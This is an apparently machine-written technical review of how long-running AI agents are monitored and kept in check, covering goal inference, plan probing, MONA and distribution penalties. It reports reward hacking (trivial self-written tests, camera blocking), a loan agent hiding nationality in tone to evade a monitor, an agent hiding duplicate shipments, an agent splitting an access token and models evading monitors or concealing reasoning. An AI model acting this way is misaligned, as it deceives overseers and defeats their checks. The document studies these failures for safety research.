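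A step-level monitor can raise a false alarm at every action. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, it will interrupt 39% of harmless runs with 49 actions. A check at the end of the run can raise only one false alarm per run, but because most real runs are safe, its false alarms can still outnumber the unsafe runs it catches. If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that performs as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on complete HINTBench runs would raise about 280 false alarms for each unsafe run it caught, so someone would need a quick way to review them.

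The computation a monitor needs also depends on how often it rereads the history. The long runs in AgentDoG2 average about 57,500 tokens, so reading a run once at the end means processing about that many. Rereading the history so far before each of 49 actions means processing about 1.4 million tokens, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. Smaller models make frequent checks more practical. One set of run-level guards in AgentDoG2 outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning and takes between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds per long run.

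A monitor can also save work by keeping a short memory of the run and updating it after each step, but it may discard an early clue before its importance becomes clear. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the safety score of such a monitor fell from 78% to 55% as the text grew longer. Their own system compresses the full trajectory into a summary, then reads the original alongside it. Its score fell only from 79% to 76%, but it can't make the summary until it has the whole trajectory.

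## Inferring goals and reading plans inside the agent

Rollouts and run-level monitors show what a policy does in the situations it meets. To predict what it will do in a new situation, people usually start with a guess about its goal. Someone who knows that a neighbour is walking to the station can predict that she will take another street if her usual one is closed, without having seen her do it. Researchers have tried to infer the goals of trained policies from their behaviour, and to read goals and plans directly from the computations inside the network.

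### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a given policy or a record of its actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. They assumed that the observed policy was optimal, so a reward counts as an explanation if no other policy would do better under it.

Far too many rewards pass that test. A reward of zero everywhere explains every policy, because if nothing matters, no action is a mistake. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits, and so does adding the potential-based bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell had described a year earlier. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set. A reward R explains an optimal policy if there is some way to assign a value Ψ to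 every state so that

average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality only for the best actions. The average is over the states s′ that the action might lead to. An analyst can choose the values Ψ freely and then fill in a reward that satisfies the condition, so there are infinitely many solutions.

An agent's mistakes help narrow down which rewards it could be pursuing. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and the relationship between severity and frequency is known, then the frequency of each action indicates how much worse it is than the best one. Skalse and colleagues show that two kinds of ambiguity remain even with unlimited data, one from potential-based bonuses and the other from actions with uncertain results. For example, suppose an agent opens boxes that contain a coin or a key with equal probability. A reward of 1 for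 either object averages 1 per box, as does a reward of 101 for a coin and −99 for a key, so the agent behaves identically under both.

This ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the same environment, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour there. But if every box in a new environment contains a key, an agent with the first reward will open boxes and an agent with the second will avoid them. The paper proves that wherever an action's possible results change, the inferred reward could give that action any average value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as they do here.

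Watching the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity about its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent always maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to each new environment, which is unlikely to be true of language models.

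### Two goals, one set of moves

A small invented grid shows how the choice of environment matters. An agent starts at A and gets a reward for reaching the coin C, which is always in the top right corner during training.

```
Training layout        Test layout

. . . . C              C . . . .
. . . . .              . . . . .
. . . . .              . . . . .
. . . . .              . . . . .
A . . . .              A . . . .
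```

In the training layout, "reach the coin" and "reach the top right corner" predict the same moves from every square, so an observer who starts out considering the two goals equally likely should still do so after a million training runs. In the test layout, an agent aiming for the coin goes straight up. An agent aiming for the corner has 70 shortest paths, and only one passes over the coin. One run in the test layout is therefore better evidence of the agent's goal than all the training runs together.

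Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in CoinRun, a game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles and earns points only for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

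They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where developers set a goal that is itself a flawed proxy. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal because the coin was in its usual place in every training level.

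A success rate can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may just reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training can solve the problem, at least in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Training in a maze required more variety. When the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

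Designers also have to know which goals they need to tell apart. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was the same either way. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

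*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the problem: if training cannot distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. It is still hard to tell in advance which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem and compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each.

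### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choice, because the choice also depends on what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of having as many patients as possible do well. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital then starts treating people who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure.

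The AI has never seen how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, so more than one internal model of the disease fits everything it did and saw in training, even though Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. The table shows two such models.

| Share of patients who do well with the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
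| First internal model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second internal model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action in a new environment of this kind. Ruling one out is easier when the new condition was already common in training. If 95% of the training patients had had good blood pressure, the other 5% could not have changed the averages enough to reverse the choice. These limits apply to observers who see only the agent's behaviour, which is one reason to look inside the agent.

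A summary of behaviour loses still more information. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents separately to balance a pole on a moving cart and converted each agent's log into if-then rules. The rule sets overlapped substantially, but on new states the agents agreed on which of the two available actions to take only 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The study is small and the task simple, but it shows that policies with similar descriptions can act differently.

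### Measuring whether a policy pursues a goal

Researchers can also measure how far a policy pursues any goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a policy's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it acts at random.

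Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and walks toward the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse can pursue cheese without being perfect at it, so the method considers cheese-seekers at every level of competence. Each of them chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × utility of the action)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The method then picks the β that best predicts the real mouse, which here gives a cheese-seeker that is right 80% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actions, minus the same figure for random guessing:

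MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. If the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of possible goals for the one with the highest score.

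One of the theorems implies that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of goal-directed behaviour before a long plan finishes. But the evidence does not identify the later goal, and the observer has to measure everything about tomorrow through which the agent affects next week.

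The measure has other limits, most of which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. The observer has to be able to run various policies in the environment, so logs are not enough. The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own output, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would tell us little. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations tested. For example, the coin and the corner would get the same score in the grid's training layout.

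Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and the definition doesn't specify how finely to divide these goals. If two mice watch and respond to each other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They also object that the measure can fail to separate an agent's aims from its abilities. These objections matter less for forecasting than for philosophy, because a description of a goal that correctly predicts behaviour in several new layouts is useful even if another description would predict it equally well.

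Later researchers have tried to separate an agent's aims from its abilities. Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate what a language model can do, then compare its results on a task with the best results those abilities would allow. Arghal and colleagues report that goal-directedness measured this way differs measurably from task performance. In their own experiment, they asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate mazes to a goal square. In mazes that contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, its training text had given it a second aim that was not in the prompt.

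### Predicting five moves with and without the plan

Some agents work out a plan before they act, so researchers can test how much the plan reveals about what the agent will do. Chung and colleagues did this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

The researchers trained four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC has no such model, but its network runs several rounds of computation before each move, and it behaves as if it plans. IMPALA has no model and doesn't behave as if it plans. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate predictor network to forecast its next five moves, and they counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right.

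The predictor was right 40% of the time for MuZero when it received only the board and the current move, and 87% of the time when it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most during its search. Thinker's plans helped about as much. DRC and IMPALA have no explicit plan, so the predictor received their internal activations instead, and its accuracy improved only moderately. Even that improvement might not come from a hidden plan, since the activations may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

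The researchers then painted a random empty tile blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Plans again helped with MuZero and Thinker. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the tile had no effect on the reward and the networks did not represent it. This is a problem for predicting side effects from an agent's internals, because the agent may not represent things that its reward omits, even when its actions affect them.

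The alternative was to simulate the agents. The researchers trained a model of the game, let DRC and IMPALA play five moves in it and gave the result to the predictor. These forecasts were even better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the model was an almost perfect copy of the game. They then made the game harder to model accurately by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or blurring its position. This generally hurt forecasts of moves more when they used simulation than when they used plans. A poor simulation produces boards unlike any the policy has encountered, so the policy behaves strangely, whereas a planner can still follow a plan made with a rough model. For forecasts about the blue tile, neither method was consistently better.

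### A plan in a network without a planner

Chung and colleagues left open whether DRC's activations contain a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in three steps that the activations do.

First, they used linear probes to look for information about the agent's future moves. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can only take weighted sums of a network's activations. It can compute very little by itself, so its success suggests that the network has already computed the answer. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but they did far better than probes given the board itself.

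Second, they combined the answers for all the squares into a map of arrows, which usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. As the network computed, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the maps predicted its later actions more accurately.

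Third, they changed the plan to see whether the behaviour would follow. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route pointed along that route. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of about the same size.

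| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Random change, same levels | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Redirect a box | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Random change, same levels | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The third step is the most important because a probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses, and here the agent acted on the altered plan. The DRC result therefore confirms that a model-free agent can learn to plan, but the map does not show whether the agent pushes the boxes for the sake of the reward.

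In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of a similar network without probes. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, or sets of activations with one value per square, directly store future moves. Erasing the memory of those channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some channels predicted moves more than ten steps ahead, up to the end of the level. They also found the weights that extend a path from one square to the next. Making these weights 1.4 times as strong let an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

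### From a puzzle to months in the world

All of this evidence comes from a game with fixed rules, a fully visible board and no other players. Five moves are only a small part of one level. If errors were independent, 87% accuracy over five moves would mean about 97% accuracy per move. The chance of predicting every move correctly would then fall to 25% over 50 moves and 6% over 100. By comparison, the invented video app makes 7,300 recommendations to one viewer in a year.

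Most forecasts don't require predicting every action. To know whether a viewer will end up stuck, the company needs only the state distribution, and many different sequences of videos lead to the same distribution. A more basic limit is that even a perfect reading of an agent's current plan would not predict how that plan will change. MuZero searches again before every move and may abandon its previous plan. Over months, an agent will also receive information that it could not have planned for, and its developers may retrain it.

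Recent work has extended these methods to language models, though not to much longer plans. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode up to ten moves from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B at the start of a maze. Their decoder identified the next move correctly 66% of the time just after the model had written out its reasoning. It got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Plans of five or more moves were easier to decode before the model had reasoned than after, possibly because reasoning narrowed its focus to the next move.

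They also decoded a rough map of the maze and found that 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on that map. Many apparent failures may therefore come from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence that the model uses the information the probes decode is much weaker than in Sokoban. Changing the activations in a single layer had no effect on the model's moves. Changes had an effect only when made in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text.

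Studies of ordinary writing have found even shorter plans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, selects a target ahead of time and fits the words before it to that target, within a single line. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes used to predict tokens eight positions ahead in general text did no better than guessing from token frequency. A linear probe may miss a plan that the network stores in a more complicated form, but it is also possible that there is often no long plan, because the model chooses its words as it goes along.

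### Written reasoning

A language model that works for hours can also keep a plan in the text it writes. It may reason in words before each action, list its tasks and leave notes for later. A monitor can read this text much as the Sokoban predictor read MuZero's search. For example, Grok 4.7's note about hiding duplicate shipments in Vending-Bench 2 revealed a policy that would have been hard to infer from any one message to a supplier.

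The comparison with MuZero is limited because MuZero's search determines its move by construction, while a language model's written reasoning only influences what the model does next. The reasoning may omit things that matter to the choice, and the model may not act on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took prohibited actions after raising concerns about them. Chung and colleagues' experiment suggests measuring how informative the reasoning is by trying to predict a model's next actions with and without it and comparing the results.

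The reasoning may also be missing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Innocent-looking reasoning, or none at all, is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model has no harmful plan. Monitoring actions alone is not a safe substitute. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones had. The institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

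That increases the need for tools that read the network itself, but they cannot yet replace other methods. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has shifted its focus to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A fluent translation can still be wrong, so these tools need the kind of test that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, in which researchers change the plan they think they have read and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

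## Training methods that limit horizon or optimisation

Developers would depend less on reading an agent's plans if training did not reward harmful ones. Some training methods shorten the agent's horizon and others limit how far optimisation can move the policy, but all of them can also block good plans.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the whole return that follows it. In MONA, an action gets credit only for its own reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

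r₀ + approval₀

The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but it must judge each action without seeing the outcome. To train a neural network this way, developers collect runs as usual, cut them into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward and treat every step as a complete run. A reward at step 2 then cannot reinforce what the agent did at step 1. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's foresight about which actions will help later.

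The method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return. The overseer only has to see no special merit in the step that sets up the hack, and does not have to recognise the hack itself.

### Three test environments

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model grades whether the tests are correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. With ordinary training, the agent learned to make its own tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the score for the code could not influence how it wrote the tests. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones. The set-up is somewhat artificial,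 since the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. By design, nationality always predicts the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

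The ordinary agent exceeded that limit while almost never triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed close to 0.4. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent still hid the information, so pressure from the monitor did not cause the hiding.

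The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The run ends when a camera sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and earn 2 points instead of 1. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and a run lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalty for the extra steps is always smaller than the reward for the second box. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, and the one-step MONA agent did not. When the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering it.

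### What MONA does not prevent

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacks. In the programming environment, the agent could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. It could also win approval by making a bad action look promising. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

The protection also weakens if approval depends on real outcomes. In the loan environment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each run and used its result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to that signal. Approval based on a prediction market could cause the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the final reward and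 passes it back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Selecting among trained agents can also reintroduce a longer horizon, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A developer who trained ten MONA agents and released the one with the highest total reward would apply similar but much weaker selection pressure.

### Good plans that the overseer cannot see

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising plan that wins is good. But when the reward is flawed, a surprising plan that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

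The reward a MONA agent gives up can grow with the horizon. In an invented example, a plan earns nothing for 50 steps and 2 points per step afterwards, while ordinary work earns 1 point per step. If the overseer sees no value in the preparation, a MONA agent will keep doing ordinary work. At γ = 0.99, it gives up 21 of a possible 121 discounted points, or 17%. This rises to about 47% at γ = 0.999.

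A better overseer reduces the loss in performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return an expert would get from the next state, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and so is optimal if the expert is.

Developers can also compromise by counting real rewards for the next few steps and approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, this helped the agent finish its task when the approval was noisy, but too long a horizon brought back the camera trick. The safe horizon was longer when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, but in practice developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

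### Attempts to extend the result

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the original team's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. This check confirms the published comparison but is not an independent training run.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two small classifiers, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely gets anything done has little opportunity to hack, so the result is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking,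 which gives up one of MONA's main advantages.

The original team had tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this collusion. The agents trained the ordinary way tried ways to coordinate but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

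### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach keeps the long horizon but penalises the agent for moving too far from a reference policy that people already accept. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to that policy. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

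In the highway simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy under ordinary driving, and parking a car on the ramp forever counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition classes almost all proxies as hackable, so it cannot separate reasonable ones from useless ones. The 2026 paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on the newer definition.

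The definition leads to a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The correlation is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's distribution over states and actions has moved from the reference policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of time there divided by the reference policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The guarantee applies only if the reference policy sometimes visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

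Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ² divergence. The penalty is scaled by √(1 − r²), where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so it shrinks as the correlation rises. The factor is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.14 when r is 0.99.

The penalty can work even where a high correlation is not enough. In Marklund and colleagues' commuter example, the best policy for the proxy stays on the train for ever. If the reference policy keeps completing the journey, it spends about 1% of its time on the train. Staying there raises the proxy by 0.40 standard deviations but incurs a penalty of about 1.00, so training would not produce this change.

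### Why states matter more than action probabilities

Developers of language models use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Over a long run, small differences in those probabilities can lead the policies to very different states. In the invented video app, suppose one kind of video always turns a casual viewer into a stuck one. Policy A shows it once in 1,000 recommendations to casual viewers, and policy B once in 10,000. With B as the reference, the average χ² between their action probabilities is about 0.004. The χ² between their state distributions is about 2, because viewers are stuck half the time under A and 9% of the time under B.

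Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in the blood sugar simulator. They reversed the roles that Pan and colleagues had given the rewards, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy favoured cheaper treatment. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its action probabilities, but the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, of the possible penalties on action probabilities, almost none can provide a general guarantee like theirs. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot trained on single responses but differ for agents that take many turns.

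The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). Both penalties use χ². In the tomato task, a robot waters plants but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a spot from which every plant looks watered.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
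| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented hacking in all four simulations. In the traffic and blood sugar simulations, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, it achieved only 11%, apparently because much better policies lay too far from the reference policy.

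These figures are somewhat optimistic. For each method, the researchers reported results at the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, which a real developer could not measure. The method also has to estimate the distance between state distributions by training a second network to distinguish the states each policy visits. Farquhar and colleagues object more broadly that distance from an earlier policy does not measure danger. A penalty may block a harmless new idea while allowing a small but harmful change.

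*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) limits optimisation by giving a reward less weight when several value estimates or simulated human raters disagree about an action. The method reduced hacking by up to 93.6% in small test environments. However, it assumes that rewards are most wrong where estimates and raters disagree most. The score in CoastRunners was unambiguous, and an agent that had circled the lagoon thousands of times could predict it well, so this kind of uncertainty might not reveal the flaw in the reward.

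### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took a different approach in 2020 with attainable utility preservation. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. In a simple form, the agent trains on

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

R is the ordinary reward and n is the number of other goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The formula averages the changes across these goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

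Suppose an agent could earn 10 points on each of three other goals if it did nothing now. Disabling its off switch would raise each figure to 14 and earn 1 extra point of ordinary reward. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 2 points, which is more than the agent would gain by disabling the switch. The formula counts losses of ability as well as gains, so it also penalises breaking something useful. The other goals can be random, so designers do not have to list everything they want to protect. The method is a rough way to meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that an agent leave omitted attributes as they were.

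The first experiments used grids small enough to compute every Q exactly. In a larger environment, Q has to be estimated, so each additional goal is another reinforcement-learning problem, and errors in the estimates become errors in the penalty. Turner and other colleagues later used a single random goal in SafeLife, a more complex grid game, and the agent completed its tasks with fewer side effects. Using one goal reduced the computation, but useful goals are harder to choose for an agent that works with real software and people.

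The method also needs a harmless way for the agent to do nothing. This is easy to provide in a grid, but a car on a motorway cannot safely stop acting, and neither can an agent halfway through moving a database. The method may also penalise useful preparation, since installing a tool or getting access to a file helps with many goals, while a lie to a customer may incur little penalty because it leaves the agent's abilities almost unchanged.

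### Training a model to remember its instructions

OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions over long rollouts. The company reports that the model then "remained aligned through longer rollouts", but gives no figures. This training addresses drift within a run without requiring a shorter horizon.

Better memory can help only if forgetting caused the problem. It would not have helped when the model split an access token, because the model knew it was getting around a check. Qwen3-235B drifted from its goal despite doing well on a direct test of following instructions, which also suggests caution. The training may work better for an instruction given hours earlier than for a limit that nobody stated or that the model treats as an obstacle.

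### How much capability do the limits cost?

Agents are useful for long jobs partly because they can find plans that bring benefits only after many steps, including plans people would not have thought of. It is hard to measure how much useful performance a limit removes, because the lost reward may have come from hacking. In the loan environment, MONA gave up reward that the agent could earn only by using nationality. In the programming environment, it improved the results that mattered. But Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments to produce multi-step hacks, and neither required a good plan that the overseer could not understand.

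In other experiments, the loss in performance varied widely. In Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender, the one-step policy got 24% less engagement than the long-horizon policy, though much of the difference came from changing users' tastes. Early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The state-distribution penalty lost about 15% of the possible improvement in two of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations and 89% in the epidemic simulation.

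None of these figures comes from a language model working for hours or days. MONA's language-model tests had only two steps per run. Applying MONA to Tencent's terminal agent could require more than 300 judgements for one long run, although another model could make them.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss them. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and OpenAI did not report shortening the horizon of its long-running model in 2026.

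## Rules and oversight for long-run behaviour

Someone has to judge how a system behaves after release, whatever training method the developer chose. Most rules for this apply to one output at a time, such as an answer, a loan decision or a proposed command. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent can make the run finish by loosening the error tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, but both hide evidence that something is wrong with the physics. Some failures of this kind are obvious, but others "appear only after repeated small decisions".

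Suppose a rule flags any single change of more than 10% to the tolerance. An agent that loosens the tolerance by 5% before each of 50 runs never triggers the rule, but ends with a tolerance more than 11 times as loose as the original. Lowering the limit to 1% hardly helps, because 250 changes of just under 1% loosen the tolerance by about as much. The rule has to compare the current tolerance with the original one, so someone has to keep the original on record and decide how large a difference to allow.

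### Reward Reports

In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues argued that designers should record the choices behind a reinforcement-learning system, because those choices create risks that testing its outputs can miss. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes right before a stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may crawl along to save fuel or to prepare for busy junctions miles ahead. A poorly chosen reward can lead to reward hacking. They suggest looking for this by removing one part of the reward at a time and checking how the behaviour changes.

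Designers also choose what information the agent receives. At a four-way stop, a self-driving car might track only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' gaze and drivers' hand signals. If one company's cars came to dominate a city, the authorities might redesign the streets to suit those cars' sensors, an outcome the white paper calls regulatory capture. Learning systems that share an environment may also react to one another before any regulator can step in. Trading programs reacted to one another this way in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the market briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value.

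The white paper oversimplifies by pairing each design choice with one main risk. In the invented boat race, for instance, whether the agent exploited its reward depended on the horizon.

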